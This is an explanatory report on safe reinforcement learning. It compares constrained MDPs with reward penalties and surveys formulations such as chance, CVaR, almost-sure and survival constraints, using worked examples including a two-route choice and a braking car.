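# Safe reinforcement learning with constraints on states and actions: formulations and their effect on the learning objective

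## What does a safety constraint say that a reward does not?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program that acts in an environment) learns by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training makes actions that lead to more reward more likely. Safe reinforcement learning deals with agents whose mistakes can do harm. For example, a robot arm that moves at random while it learns to assemble parts could injure someone nearby. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists autonomous driving, healthcare and the fine-tuning of language models among other applications.

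Researchers usually write the safety requirement as a constraint, so the agent maximises reward subject to a limit on another quantity. A designer could instead subtract points for harm and leave the agent a single number to maximise. The two approaches are sometimes equivalent, but they can differ even in a single choice between two roads.

### Markov decision processes and values

A Markov decision process (MDP) models sequential choice using a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s,a) for taking action a in state s, and transition probabilities P(s′|s,a) for the next state s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of taking each action a in each state s. It is deterministic if, in each state, one action has probability 1.

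Since an agent may act indefinitely, the usual objective shrinks later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The discounted return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10 instead of infinity.

Two functions do most of the work in what follows. The value function V(s) is the expected discounted return when the agent starts in state s and follows its policy. The action-value function Q(s,a) is the expected discounted return when the agent first takes action a, whatever the policy prefers, and follows the policy from then on. Each determines the other:

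Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · E[V(s′)]

V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) · Q(s,a)

The value of a state is the average of its action values, weighted by the policy's probabilities. An average never exceeds the largest number in it, so a policy can put all its probability on the best action in each state and lose nothing. Every MDP with finitely many states and actions therefore has a deterministic optimal policy. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog essay, adds that a single deterministic policy can be optimal from every starting state.

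### Costs and budgets

A constrained MDP (CMDP) is an MDP with at least one cost: a number c(s,a), attached to a state-action pair, that measures harm and stays separate from reward. A typical cost is 1 when a robot touches something it should avoid and 0 otherwise. Expected discounted cost has the same definition as expected discounted return, with c in place of r. The designer chooses a budget d, the largest amount of cost that the constraint allows, and a policy is feasible if its expected cost is at most d. The problem is then to find, among the feasible policies, one with the highest expected return. With several costs, each has its own budget and a feasible policy must respect them all. (A cap on expected cost is only one form that a limit can take.)

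The standard reference, *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Altman, 1999), considers a single controller with several objectives, such as the short delays and high throughput wanted in telecommunications. The controller optimises one objective subject to inequality constraints on the others. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard formalism for safe exploration because safety engineers already think in terms of identifying hazards and keeping the system away from them.

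### The two-route example

An agent has to make one choice. The short route has reward 10 and cost 1, the long route has reward 6 and cost 0, and the budget allows an expected cost of at most 0.2. Let p be the probability of taking the short route. Then

expected reward = 10p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 4p

expected cost = p

Reward rises with p, so the best feasible policy uses the whole budget. It takes the short route with probability 0.2 and earns 6.8 on average. Always taking the short route earns 10 but uses five times the budget, and always taking the long route earns only 6 and uses none of it. The optimal policy therefore has to randomize, whereas an ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy.

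The number of constraints limits how much randomness is needed. According to *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, a problem with M constraints and at least one feasible policy has an optimal policy that uses at most M more actions than a deterministic one. In a finite problem, this policy randomizes in at most M states. Here there is one constraint, and the agent randomizes between two actions in one state.

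Expected cost is also an average over starting points, so a budget on it lets the agent take more risk in some episodes if others are harmless. Suppose that half of all episodes begin somewhere with no choice to make and no cost. The agent can then take the short route with probability 0.4 whenever it does face the choice, and the average is still 0.2. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* works through a similar case with two states and shows that no single memoryless policy is optimal for every distribution of starting states.

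The same essay acknowledges that randomised policies are hard to defend in practice. A self-driving car that chooses its actions at random, for example, raises questions about accountability and explanation. But requiring a deterministic policy lowers the reward by 0.8 in the example, and it also makes CMDPs harder to solve in general. Even checking whether a feasible deterministic policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all such problems. With randomisation allowed, a CMDP becomes a linear program, which standard solvers handle well.

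### Folding the cost into the reward

The alternative is to drop the budget and subtract β·c from the reward, where β is a fixed penalty weight. Algorithms that do this are still in use; *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites one named PPOCost. In the two-route example, the short route is now worth 10 − β and the long route 6. The agent always takes the short route if β is below 4 and the long route if β is above 4. At β = 4 the routes tie, so every mixture of them scores 6, and so does always taking the short route. No value of β makes the correct policy, p = 0.2, the only optimal one.

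This failure is general. Replacing the constraint with a fixed penalty in the reward turns the CMDP into an ordinary MDP, which always has a deterministic optimal policy, but in some CMDPs every deterministic policy is infeasible or suboptimal. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a less artificial example. A patrolling agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a hub between them. From the hub it can move to either region, and from a region it can stay or return to the hub. Choosing each available move with equal probability solves the problem exactly, with a third of the time spent in each place. A deterministic policy always leaves the hub for the same region and so neglects the other, yet some deterministic policy is optimal under any fixed weighting of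 the rewards for being in the three places.

Fines and budgets also have different effects when rewards change. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the pay is high enough, reckless driving is profitable. Similarly, in the two-route example, the agent takes the long route when the fine is 5. If the reward of the short route rises from 10 to 20, the agent always takes the short route, and expected cost goes from 0 to 1 even though the fine is the same. Under the budget, p stays at 0.2, while the exchange rate, which is the reward given up per unit of cost avoided, rises from 4 to 14. A constraint fixes the allowed amount of harm and leaves the algorithm to find this rate, typically by adjusting a penalty weight called a multiplier.

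Ray and colleagues add that a designer cannot know before training which penalty weight will produce the desired level of safety. If the weight is too low, the agent behaves unsafely, and if it is too high, the agent may learn nothing. They also note that safety requirements tend to have a saturation point, past which reducing the cost further no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. A cost limit marks that point. Because a fixed penalty weight does not, the agent in the example, with a weight of 5, gives up 0.8 of reward to remove harm that the designer was prepared to accept.

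Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, tested how hard it is to find a fixed penalty weight that meets a constraint. They used a small classification problem in which the average predicted probability of one class had to reach 70%, and tried 20 weights across six orders of magnitude. The 14 lowest left the average between about 50% and 54%, the six highest pushed it to 75% or beyond, and none came within a percentage point of the target. A method that adjusted the weight during training hit the target with 15 of 20 step sizes from the same grid, and reached 84% accuracy, against 74% for the closest fixed weight. They grant that a finer search might well have found a fixed weight that works, so the experiment, which is not a reinforcement-learning one, mostly shows that tuning is tedious. Their argument about accountability seems stronger. Lowering a penalty weight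 can pass for routine tuning even though it permits more harm, whereas raising a constraint's limit is visibly a decision to permit more harm.

There is a good case for putting a penalty in the reward instead of imposing a constraint. The problem is then a plain MDP, so every standard algorithm applies without modification. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues acknowledge this advantage, though they criticize the approach. Ramirez and colleagues accept that fixed penalty weights often give an adequate baseline and suit soft preferences better than constraints do. For example, if a designer would like a robot to use less electricity but has no particular threshold in mind, a constraint would impose an arbitrary limit. A fixed penalty also tends to produce a deterministic policy, which is easier to explain to a regulator than a randomized one.

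Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that any goal can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. If that were true without qualification, constraints would be a convenience at best. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues set out to specify the implicit requirements that goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* concludes that CMDPs are "genuinely different from MDPs" and that the hypothesis looks limiting for anyone who starts with a constraint.

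Another objection, this one to constraints themselves, is that they only move the specification problem to the cost function. Someone still has to write that function, and a hazard the designer overlooked has zero cost, however strict the budget. Ray and colleagues reply that separating the "don'ts" from the "dos" should at least make the don'ts reusable. For example, a cost for striking a human applies whatever the robot is building, while a reward for assembling widgets is of little help with the next product. This is plausible, but they offer it as a conjecture, and it doesn't address hazards the designer overlooked.

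A hybrid approach penalizes only the excess over the budget. In the two-route example, the objective becomes 6 + 4p − ρ·max(0, p − 0.2), and any ρ above 4 gives exactly p = 0.2. Penalizing the square of the excess instead gives p = 0.2 + 2/ρ, which is always slightly over budget (0.22 when ρ is 100). *CSPO* (2026) notes more generally that smooth penalties typically need an infinite coefficient to be exact, and that only certain penalties with a kink are exact with a finite one. Large coefficients can also make training noisy and the resulting policy too cautious. The excess depends on the policy's average cost, so it cannot be computed for a single step. Such a penalty is therefore a constraint in different notation, and a standard algorithm cannot use it as a reward.

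### Rewarding randomness

In a CMDP, randomness is a way of spending a budget exactly. A large family of algorithms rewards randomness for its own sake, budget or no budget. The measure they use is entropy, which for a policy in state s is

H(s) = −Σₐ π(a|s) · log π(a|s)

Entropy is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. A deterministic choice has entropy 0, a fair coin has log 2 ≈ 0.69, and the maximum for n actions is log n. The 20/80 mixture from the two-route example has entropy 0.50.

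The maximum-entropy objective is the expected discounted sum of r + αH, where r is the reward, H is the policy's entropy, and the temperature α sets the weight on entropy. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) built a widely used algorithm on this objective in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*. They chose it because the policy explores more widely, gives equally attractive actions equal probability, and, in their experiments, learned considerably faster than methods with the ordinary objective.

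To find the best policy, take one state and suppose that the action values Q(s,a) are known, with any future entropy bonuses counted in. The task is to choose probabilities that maximise Σₐ π(a|s)·Q(s,a) + αH(s). As *Beyond Imitation* (2025) points out, this expression is strictly concave in the probabilities, so it has exactly one maximiser. (The two-route problem at a price of 4 had no such property, which is why every mixture tied.) At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another must gain nothing, and this requires Q(s,a) − α·log π(a|s) to be the same number for every action. Call that number V(s). Solving for the policy gives

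π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s)) / α)

and because the probabilities must add up to 1,

V(s) = α · log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a) / α)

The softmax policy maximizes the sum of the expected action value and the entropy bonus, and the soft value V(s) is that maximum. *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (2017) gives the version for continuous actions, with an integral in place of the sum. Successive states are linked as in ordinary MDPs, by Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ·E[V(s′)], except that V is now the soft value.

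*Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) describes this log-sum-exp as a softened maximum. It is never below the largest action value and exceeds it by at most α·log n, a gap that shrinks to 0 as the temperature α does. In that limit the problem reduces to the ordinary MDP, and the policy approaches an even split among the actions tied for best, as *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes.

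Now drop the budget from the two-route example and set the temperature to 1. The probability of the short route is

e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + e⁶) = 1 / (1 + e⁻⁴) ≈ 0.98

The soft value is 10.02, of which 9.93 is expected reward and 0.09 is entropy. Haarnoja and colleagues stress that the scale of the rewards matters here, unlike in an ordinary MDP. Dividing both rewards by 10 leaves the ordinary optimum unchanged but lowers the softmax probability of the short route from 0.98 to 0.60. Raising the temperature to 10 has the same effect. No temperature lowers the probability to one half, because the route with the higher reward is always more likely. The expected cost is 0.98 at temperature 1, nearly five times the budget, and no temperature brings it below 0.5.

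## In what forms can a safety constraint be written?

The budget in the two-route example limits expected cost. A policy can stay within it by causing one collision in every five episodes or a minor scrape in every episode, and few people would consider these equally safe. Researchers therefore write safety constraints in several other ways, and a policy that satisfies one can badly violate another.

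### Seven formulations

Wachi and colleagues sort the literature into seven common formulations. All of them maximise expected discounted reward and differ only in the constraint. In the table, an episode runs from step 0 to step T, and cₜ ≥ 0 is the cost at step t. The symbols d and dₜ are limits on cost, δ is a limit on probability, and U is a set of unsafe states. The indicator 1{sₜ ∈ U} is 1 if the agent is in an unsafe state at step t and 0 otherwise.

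| Formulation | Constraint | A situation it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | E[Σₜ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d | Fuel burned by a delivery fleet |
| Expected visits to unsafe states | E[Σₜ γᵗ1{sₜ ∈ U}] ≤ d | A robot at a disaster site with damaged rooms |
| Joint chance constraint | P(sₜ ∈ U for at least one t) ≤ δ | A drone that may crash in at most 1% of flights |
| Expected cost at each step | E[cₜ] ≤ dₜ for every t | Average noise from a fleet, with a lower limit at night |
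| Almost-sure total cost | P(Σₜ γᵗcₜ ≤ d) = 1 | Energy drawn from a battery on one charge |
| Almost-sure cost at each step, fixed limit | P(cₜ ≤ d) = 1 for every t | A planetary rover that must never climb too steep a slope |
| Almost-sure cost at each step, varying limit | P(cₜ ≤ dₜ) = 1 for every t | A car on a road where the speed limit changes |

"Almost surely" means with probability 1. The chance constraint is "joint" because it covers the whole episode. Limiting the risk at each step separately is much weaker. For example, if each of 100 steps carries an independent 1% risk of failure, about 63% of episodes contain at least one failure.

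Wachi and colleagues note that almost-sure constraints usually give more safety and less reward than constraints on an expectation. In the two-route example, an almost-sure limit of 0.2 on total cost rules out the short route, so the agent earns 6 instead of 6.8. If the designer allows a 10% chance of taking the short route, the agent earns 6.4.

The survey also mentions rules that do not fit the table. Some financial applications limit the variance of the return, and some researchers write constraints in temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events. A designer may also be unable to score the safety of each step numerically. Low and Kumar (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, assume only that someone can label a stretch of behaviour safe or unsafe. They train a neural network on such labels and require that the proportion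 of safe trajectories exceed a threshold. In their experiments, a policy based only on the current state could not fully satisfy the constraint, because whether an action was safe depended on what had happened before.

### Three policies with the same expected cost

The following three policies each have an expected cost of 0.2 per episode, so they all satisfy a budget of 0.2 on expected cost. The two-route policy has cost 1 with probability 0.2 and cost 0 otherwise. A steady policy has cost 0.2 in every episode. A rare-disaster policy has cost 2 with probability 0.1 and cost 0 otherwise.

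A constraint on the tail of the cost distribution, meaning the worst episodes, separates them. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost in the worst fraction q of episodes. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, use a definition equivalent to this one, where Z is the cost of an episode:

CVaR(Z) = min over ν of { ν + E[max(Z − ν, 0)] / q }

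To see why this is the average of the tail, let ν be the cost at which the worst fraction q of episodes begins. Only those episodes can have costs above ν, so dividing the average excess over all episodes by q gives the average excess over the worst ones. Adding ν gives their average cost. With q = 1, CVaR is the expected cost, and as q shrinks towards 0 it approaches the highest possible cost.

CVaR over the worst tenth of episodes is 1 for the two-route policy, 0.2 for the steady policy and 2 for the rare-disaster policy. The table shows a CVaR limit of 1.5 alongside an almost-sure limit and a chance constraint.

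| Policy | Cost never above 0.2 | At most a 10% chance of cost 1 or more | Worst tenth averages at most 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-route | Fails | Fails (20%) | Passes (1) |
| Steady | Passes | Passes (0%) | Passes (0.2) |
| Rare-disaster | Fails | Passes (10%) | Fails (2) |

The chance constraint allows the rare-disaster policy and excludes the two-route policy, while the CVaR limit does the reverse. A chance constraint limits the probability of a bad episode but not its severity, so the rare-disaster policy would still satisfy it if each disaster had a cost of 200.

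Chow and colleagues make this criticism of value at risk (VaR), the smallest cost that at least a fraction 1 − q of episodes do not exceed. With q = 0.1, the rare-disaster policy has a VaR of 0, lower than the steady policy's 0.2. They find chance constraints most useful when the failure state is well defined, such as a robot hitting an obstacle.

The same policy shows why the definition of CVaR needs the minimum. CVaR is often described as the expected cost given that the cost is at least the VaR. That works for continuous distributions, but here the VaR is 0 and every episode has a cost of at least 0, so the description would give 0.2, the average over all episodes.

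If the limits share one threshold d, the almost-sure limit is the strictest, followed by the CVaR limit. A policy whose cost never exceeds d also keeps the average cost of its worst tenth of episodes at or below d, which is the CVaR limit. A policy that meets the CVaR limit also has an expected cost of at most d, and at most a tenth of its episodes cost more than d, because if more did, the average of the worst tenth would exceed d. In the two-route example with d = 0.2, the best reward is 6.8 under the expected-cost limit, 6.08 under the CVaR limit and 6 under the almost-sure limit.

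An agent can satisfy a limit on average cost and still exceed the budget often and by a wide margin. In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) trained a simulated car to reach goals among hazards with a cost budget of 25 per episode. One version of their agent, which limited expected cost, averaged 24.4 but exceeded 25 in 36% of episodes, with an average of 46 in those episodes. Another version, which limited the expected excess over the budget, E[max(Z − 25, 0)], exceeded 25 in 9% of episodes, with an average of 31 in those episodes, while its return fell only from 34.0 to 33.3. That comparison may understate the loss in return, because a variant trained for this one budget with a limit on expected cost had a return of 36.8.

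Constraining the expected excess to be exactly zero is equivalent to imposing an almost-sure limit, because a quantity that is never negative can average zero only if it is zero with probability one. Moghimi and Ávila Pires allow a small tolerance, which is why their agent still exceeds the budget sometimes.

*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) reports the effect of averaging over starting positions in a double-pendulum task. Two algorithms that limit expected cost learned to favour the task from some positions and safety from others, so the cost varied widely between episodes.

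Much recent work replaces expected cost with another function of the episode. *SteinGate* (2026) limits the expectation of a smooth function of total cost, which a designer can shape to emphasise high-cost episodes. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) limits the CVaR of episode cost. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) allows any constraint of the form E[g] ≤ 0, where g is a bounded function of the whole trajectory. Setting g to total cost minus d gives the standard budget, and setting it to 1 − δ for episodes with a failure and −δ for those without gives the joint chance constraint.

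CVaR can also apply to individual time steps instead of whole episodes. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) limits the CVaR of a quantity such as velocity over the states and actions that a policy visits. A robot that is slightly too fast for a tenth of every episode then has the same CVaR as one that is slightly too fast throughout one episode in ten. If the limit applied to episode cost, the second robot would have the higher CVaR.

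### Using one constraint in place of another

Some of these constraints are much harder to work with than others, so it helps to know when an easier one can replace a harder one. Wachi and colleagues call one constraint a conservative approximation of another if every policy that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. Replacing the second with the first is then safe, though it may exclude good policies.

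The joint chance constraint is hard to handle directly because it is not a sum over steps. The union bound supplies a sum. If an episode contains any unsafe step, the number of unsafe steps is at least 1, and if it contains none, the number is 0. The indicator of "at least one" therefore never exceeds the count, and taking expectations gives

P(sₜ ∈ U for at least one t) ≤ E[Σₜ 1{sₜ ∈ U}]

A policy with at most 0.1 expected unsafe steps per episode has at most a 10% chance of an unsafe episode, but a policy that meets the 10% limit can have more than 0.1 expected unsafe steps. For example, a robot that enters a damaged room in 5% of episodes and spends 10 unsafe steps there meets the 10% limit, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.5, five times the substitute limit of 0.1. The expected count equals the chance of an unsafe episode times the average number of unsafe steps in such an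 episode, so the two limits coincide when an episode ends at the first unsafe step, as it does when a drone crashes.

A similar argument covers costs of any size. Episodes with a cost of k or more contribute at least k times their probability to the expected cost, so the chance of such an episode is at most E[Z]/k. An expected-cost budget of 0.1 would guarantee the 10% limit in the table above. A budget of 0.2 guarantees only a 20% limit, which the two-route policy reaches exactly.

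When the budget is zero and costs are never negative, expected-cost, CVaR and almost-sure limits all impose the same ban on costly actions, because an expected total cost of 0 means that the cost is 0 at every step with probability 1. A chance constraint with δ = 0 imposes the same ban if the cost is positive exactly in the unsafe states.

### The remaining budget

A limit on total cost is awkward for an agent that has to choose one action at a time, because whether a cost of 0.4 is acceptable now depends on what the agent has already spent. Sootla and colleagues handle this by tracking the remaining budget, written here as ηₜ. It starts at d and changes with each cost:

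η₀ = d,  ηₜ₊₁ = (ηₜ − cₜ) / γ

An episode's total discounted cost is at most d exactly when cₜ ≤ ηₜ at every step. Costs are never negative, so the running total never falls, and the final total is within the budget only if every running total is. At step t, this requires γᵗcₜ to be no more than the budget remaining after the earlier steps. Dividing by γᵗ gives cₜ ≤ ηₜ.

For example, with γ = 1, a budget of 1 and costs of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, the remaining budget before each step is 1, 0.7 and 0.2. The last cost of 0.4 is above the remaining 0.2, so it breaks the limit, and the total cost of 1.2 is above the budget of 1.

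If ηₜ becomes part of the state, the almost-sure limit on total cost turns into an almost-sure limit at each step. The policy must then depend on the remaining budget as well as the original state, so it can take risks when it has plenty left and grow careful when it does not. Sootla and colleagues trained agents for a range of starting budgets at once and could then change the budget without retraining. (How an algorithm learns with this extra variable belongs with the learning objective, below.)

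The problem remains hard after this reformulation. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies agents whose running total must stay within the budget at every moment. When costs are never negative, this is equivalent to the almost-sure limit on the total. The paper proves that finding any non-trivial approximately optimal policy is NP-hard, but that the problem becomes tractable for costs of moderate size if the agent may overrun the budget slightly. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives a single approximation method that covers expected-cost, almost-sure and anytime limits, and that also finds near-optimal deterministic policies for CMDPs.

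Wachi and colleagues apply the remaining-budget argument to averages too. They show that the expected total cost is at most d exactly when E[cₜ] ≤ E[ηₜ] at every step, and conclude that a limit on expected total cost is a special case of a limit on expected cost at each step. The equivalence is correct, but the conclusion is weaker than it appears because E[ηₜ] is the average remaining budget under a particular policy, so the threshold changes with the policy. In the per-step formulation, the designer fixes the thresholds dₜ in advance.

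A two-step example shows how a budget on expected total cost differs from fixed thresholds on the expected cost of each step. Suppose the agent can take a shortcut of cost 1 at each step, and let x and y be the probabilities that it takes the first and the second. With γ = 1, a budget of 0.2 requires x + y ≤ 0.2, which describes a triangle of policies. Fixed thresholds require x ≤ d₀ and y ≤ d₁, which describes a rectangle. To allow both the policy with x = 0.2 and y = 0 and the policy with x = 0 and y = 0.2, d₀ and d₁ must each be at least 0.2. But these thresholds also allow x = y = 0.2, which has an expected total cost of 0.4, twice the budget. Thresholds that add up to 0.2 keep the total within budget, but they exclude at least one of those two policies.

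Fixed per-step limits therefore approximate an expected-cost budget conservatively but cannot reproduce it. Policy-dependent thresholds do reproduce it, but only because they restate the running total. The almost-sure case avoids this problem because an agent can compute ηₜ from the costs it has seen in the current episode, whatever policy it follows. It cannot compute an expected cost this way, since that is an average over all the episodes it might have had. The union bound is unaffected because its proof uses the expected number of unsafe steps directly.

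### What discounting does to a late violation

Discounting is less suitable for harm than for rewards. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 100 counts as 0.37 of a collision at step 0, and one at step 500 counts as less than 0.01. A policy that is certain to crash at step 161, with a cost of 1, has an expected discounted cost of 0.198 and so satisfies a budget of 0.2. The remaining-budget formula gives the same result, because unused budget grows by a factor of 1/γ at every step. After 161 steps without any cost, an initial budget of 0.2 has grown to more than 1, which is enough to allow the crash.

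Chow and colleagues leave discounting out of their chance constraint for this reason, noting that future threats are often as important as current ones. They keep it in their CVaR constraint, which they intend mainly for finance and marketing.

Discounting also weakens the union bound, and Mestres and colleagues calculate by how much. They spread an allowed failure probability δ evenly over the steps and limit the discounted sum of unsafe steps to the discounted sum of these allowances. The failure probability is then at most δ times the average of 1/γᵗ over the episode. For δ = 10% and γ = 0.99, this bound is 17% for an episode of 100 steps. For 500 steps it is above 100%, so there is no guarantee. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) reaches the compatible conclusion that its discounted limit is a conservative approximation of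 a joint chance constraint only if γ is close enough to 1 and the horizon is short enough.

Researchers discount costs anyway because it often helps learning. Mestres and colleagues report better results with γ below 1, combined with a smoothed cost that discourages the robot from approaching the unsafe region. They note that a designer can restore the full guarantee by tightening the limit. The robot-navigation work on CVaR discounts costs only in the learned estimate of future cost and leaves the constraint undiscounted.

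The evidence favours tracking the remaining budget without discounting. Moghimi and Ávila Pires found that an agent with a discounted tracker performed much worse than all their other variants. They suggest that the discounted update inflates early costs as the episode goes on, so the agent has to learn to act over a much wider range of values. Sootla and colleagues also set the discount factor for costs to 1 in all their experiments.

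### Limits that are not budgets

A budget limits total harm, so an agent that causes less harm early on may cause more later. Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this is natural for fuel or total exposure but odd for limits on joint torque or ground-reaction force. For example, keeping the load on a walking robot's knee low for a minute does not make it acceptable to overload the knee afterwards.

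A safety constraint can also be written as a constraint on survival. After each step, an imaginary process continues with probability exp(−k·cₜ), where cₜ is the cost of the step and k sets how severely a violation counts. The process always continues after a step without cost, but may end after a costly one. The policy must keep the probability of surviving to a random time above a threshold ρ. This time equals t with probability (1 − γ)γᵗ, following the usual interpretation of discounting as a chance 1 − γ of stopping at each step.

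Let G be the cost accumulated by that random time. The expected discounted cost is E[G], and the survival probability is E[exp(−kG)]. Both summarise the distribution of G, but the exponential flattens out as G grows. With k = 1, exp(−kG) falls from 1 to 0.37 as G rises from 0 to 1, and only from 0.14 to nearly 0 as G rises from 2 to 10.

If all the cost falls on the first step and k = 1, the three policies above have survival probabilities of 0.87 (two-route), 0.82 (steady) and 0.91 (rare-disaster). CVaR ranks them in the opposite order. A survival constraint mostly limits how often things go wrong and has little effect on how badly. It suits a system that should stop at the first violation, but is a poor choice when some violations are far worse than others.

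Milosevic and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove that a survival probability can stay fixed while the expected cost grows without bound, even with two states and two actions. They also identify a case where the two constraints are equivalent. If accumulated cost has an exponential tail, an expected cost of at most d corresponds to a survival probability of at least 1/(1 + kd). For d = 0.2 and k = 1, that threshold is 0.83. The accumulated costs of the three policies do not have exponential tails, and the steady policy meets the cost budget but not the survival threshold.

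In the main experiment, a simulated humanoid with 90 muscles learned to walk under limits on velocity, force, torque and muscle use. Its gait was as realistic as that of an earlier specialised method, and peaked after 21 million steps of experience instead of 90 million. On standard benchmarks with cost budgets, the approach worked well on some tasks, but others needed a true cumulative limit.

### During training or only at the end

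All these constraints apply to a single policy, but an agent runs many policies while it learns. Wachi and colleagues separate algorithms that guarantee safety during training from those that guarantee it only after the policy has converged. Algorithms with almost-sure limits at each step usually guarantee safety during training, while those that limit total cost usually guarantee it only after convergence. Training on stored data avoids the issue, because the agent does not act in the world until training is over.

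The distinction matters most for a robot that learns on real hardware. Sootla and colleagues state that their method does not address violations during training, despite its almost-sure constraint. A later paper on the same idea, *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022), reduces these violations by varying the starting budget during training. The violations come partly from estimation errors. According to *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026), agents often underestimate the future cost of dangerous regions, so they keep breaking the limit even when a safe optimal policy exists.

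*Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) distinguishes three meanings of "safe during training." Under the first, violation is the sum of each episode's expected cost minus the budget, so episodes below the budget offset those above it. The second counts only the positive differences. The third allows no violation at all. With a budget of 0.2, an agent that alternates between policies with expected costs of 0 and 0.4 has zero violation by the first measure, but adds 0.2 every other episode by the second.

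Even the strictest of these constraints limits only expected cost. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) requires every policy that the agent runs to satisfy the expected-cost limit. With a limit of 0.2 expected collisions per episode, an agent could meet that requirement and still have about 2,000 collisions over 10,000 training episodes. Preventing collisions would require an almost-sure constraint that also holds throughout training.

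Papers also use the word "anytime" in different senses. In the 2023 work on anytime constraints, it refers to every moment within an episode, while in *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow* (2025), it refers to every iteration of training, and the constraint limits expected cost.

Mestres and colleagues extend that line of work to chance constraints and to the biased estimates that popular algorithms use. They show that if the first policy is safe, the violation stays below a small bound over K updates with probability at least 1 − Kε, where ε is the chance of a bad estimate at any one update. For 99% confidence over 1,000 updates, ε must be at most 1 in 100,000. The number of episodes needed per update grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, so making ε this small adds relatively few episodes. But that number also grows at least in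 proportion to the number of parameters in the policy, so a neural network needs many episodes. The team transferred policies from simulation to a humanoid robot and a small drone, but acknowledges that these experiments did not meet all the assumptions of the theory.

Guarantees during training also depend on what the agent knows at the start. Vignola and colleagues assume a rough model of the environment with a known bound on its error, and at least one policy that stays within the budget, with some margin, in every environment the model allows. Their agent draws a set of environments consistent with its data and runs only policies that are safe in all of them. As it collects more data, the range of consistent environments narrows and more policies become available. They note that without some prior knowledge of this kind, no policy can be certified as safe, including the first one the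 agent runs.

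## Which actions must be forbidden because of where they lead?

To keep an agent out of certain states, a designer has to work out which actions to forbid. Forbidding only the actions that lead directly to a failure state is not enough, because an earlier action can make failure unavoidable. For example, a car that hasn't hit anything can already be going too fast to stop before an obstacle, so the designer also has to forbid the acceleration that brought it to that speed.

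### A car that can no longer stop

*The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses emergency braking as its main example. A car approaches a fixed obstacle in time steps of 0.1 seconds. It travels at its current speed throughout each step, and its speed changes only at the end. Full braking slows the car at 10 m/s², or 1 m/s per step. The paper also allows gentler braking, but for simplicity the car here can only brake fully or hold its speed.

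From 10 m/s, a fully braking car travels 1.0 m in the first step, 0.9 m in the second and so on down to 0.1 m in the tenth, for a total of 5.5 m. If the obstacle is closer than that, the car will hit it whatever it does. If the obstacle is between 5.5 and 6.5 m away, the car can stop only if it brakes now, because holding its speed for one step would use up 1 m. At 6.5 m or more, it can safely hold its speed for another step.

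Suppose the car is 6 m away and holds its speed of 10 m/s for one step, which brings it to 5 m. Even if it then brakes fully, it hits the obstacle in the eighth step at 3 m/s. A monitor that detects only collisions would therefore detect nothing for at least 0.7 seconds after the collision became unavoidable.

The viability kernel is the set of viable states, those from which some policy can avoid failure forever. A state-action pair that starts in a viable state is viable if the action leads to another viable state and critical if it leads out of the kernel. At 10 m/s, holding speed is critical between 5.5 and 6.5 m. At 5 m no action is critical, because the state is already unviable.

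*Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) defines the same sets, except that it counts failures only from the next step on. Its kernel can therefore include a failure state from which the agent can recover, whereas in this report a viable state is never a failure state. The difference matters only if the agent can continue after a failure.

Viability also doesn't guarantee success. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (2019) contrasts the viability kernel with the set of states from which a system can reach a target in finite time. If obstacles block the way to the target, a robot can be viable but never reach it.

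### Safety by induction

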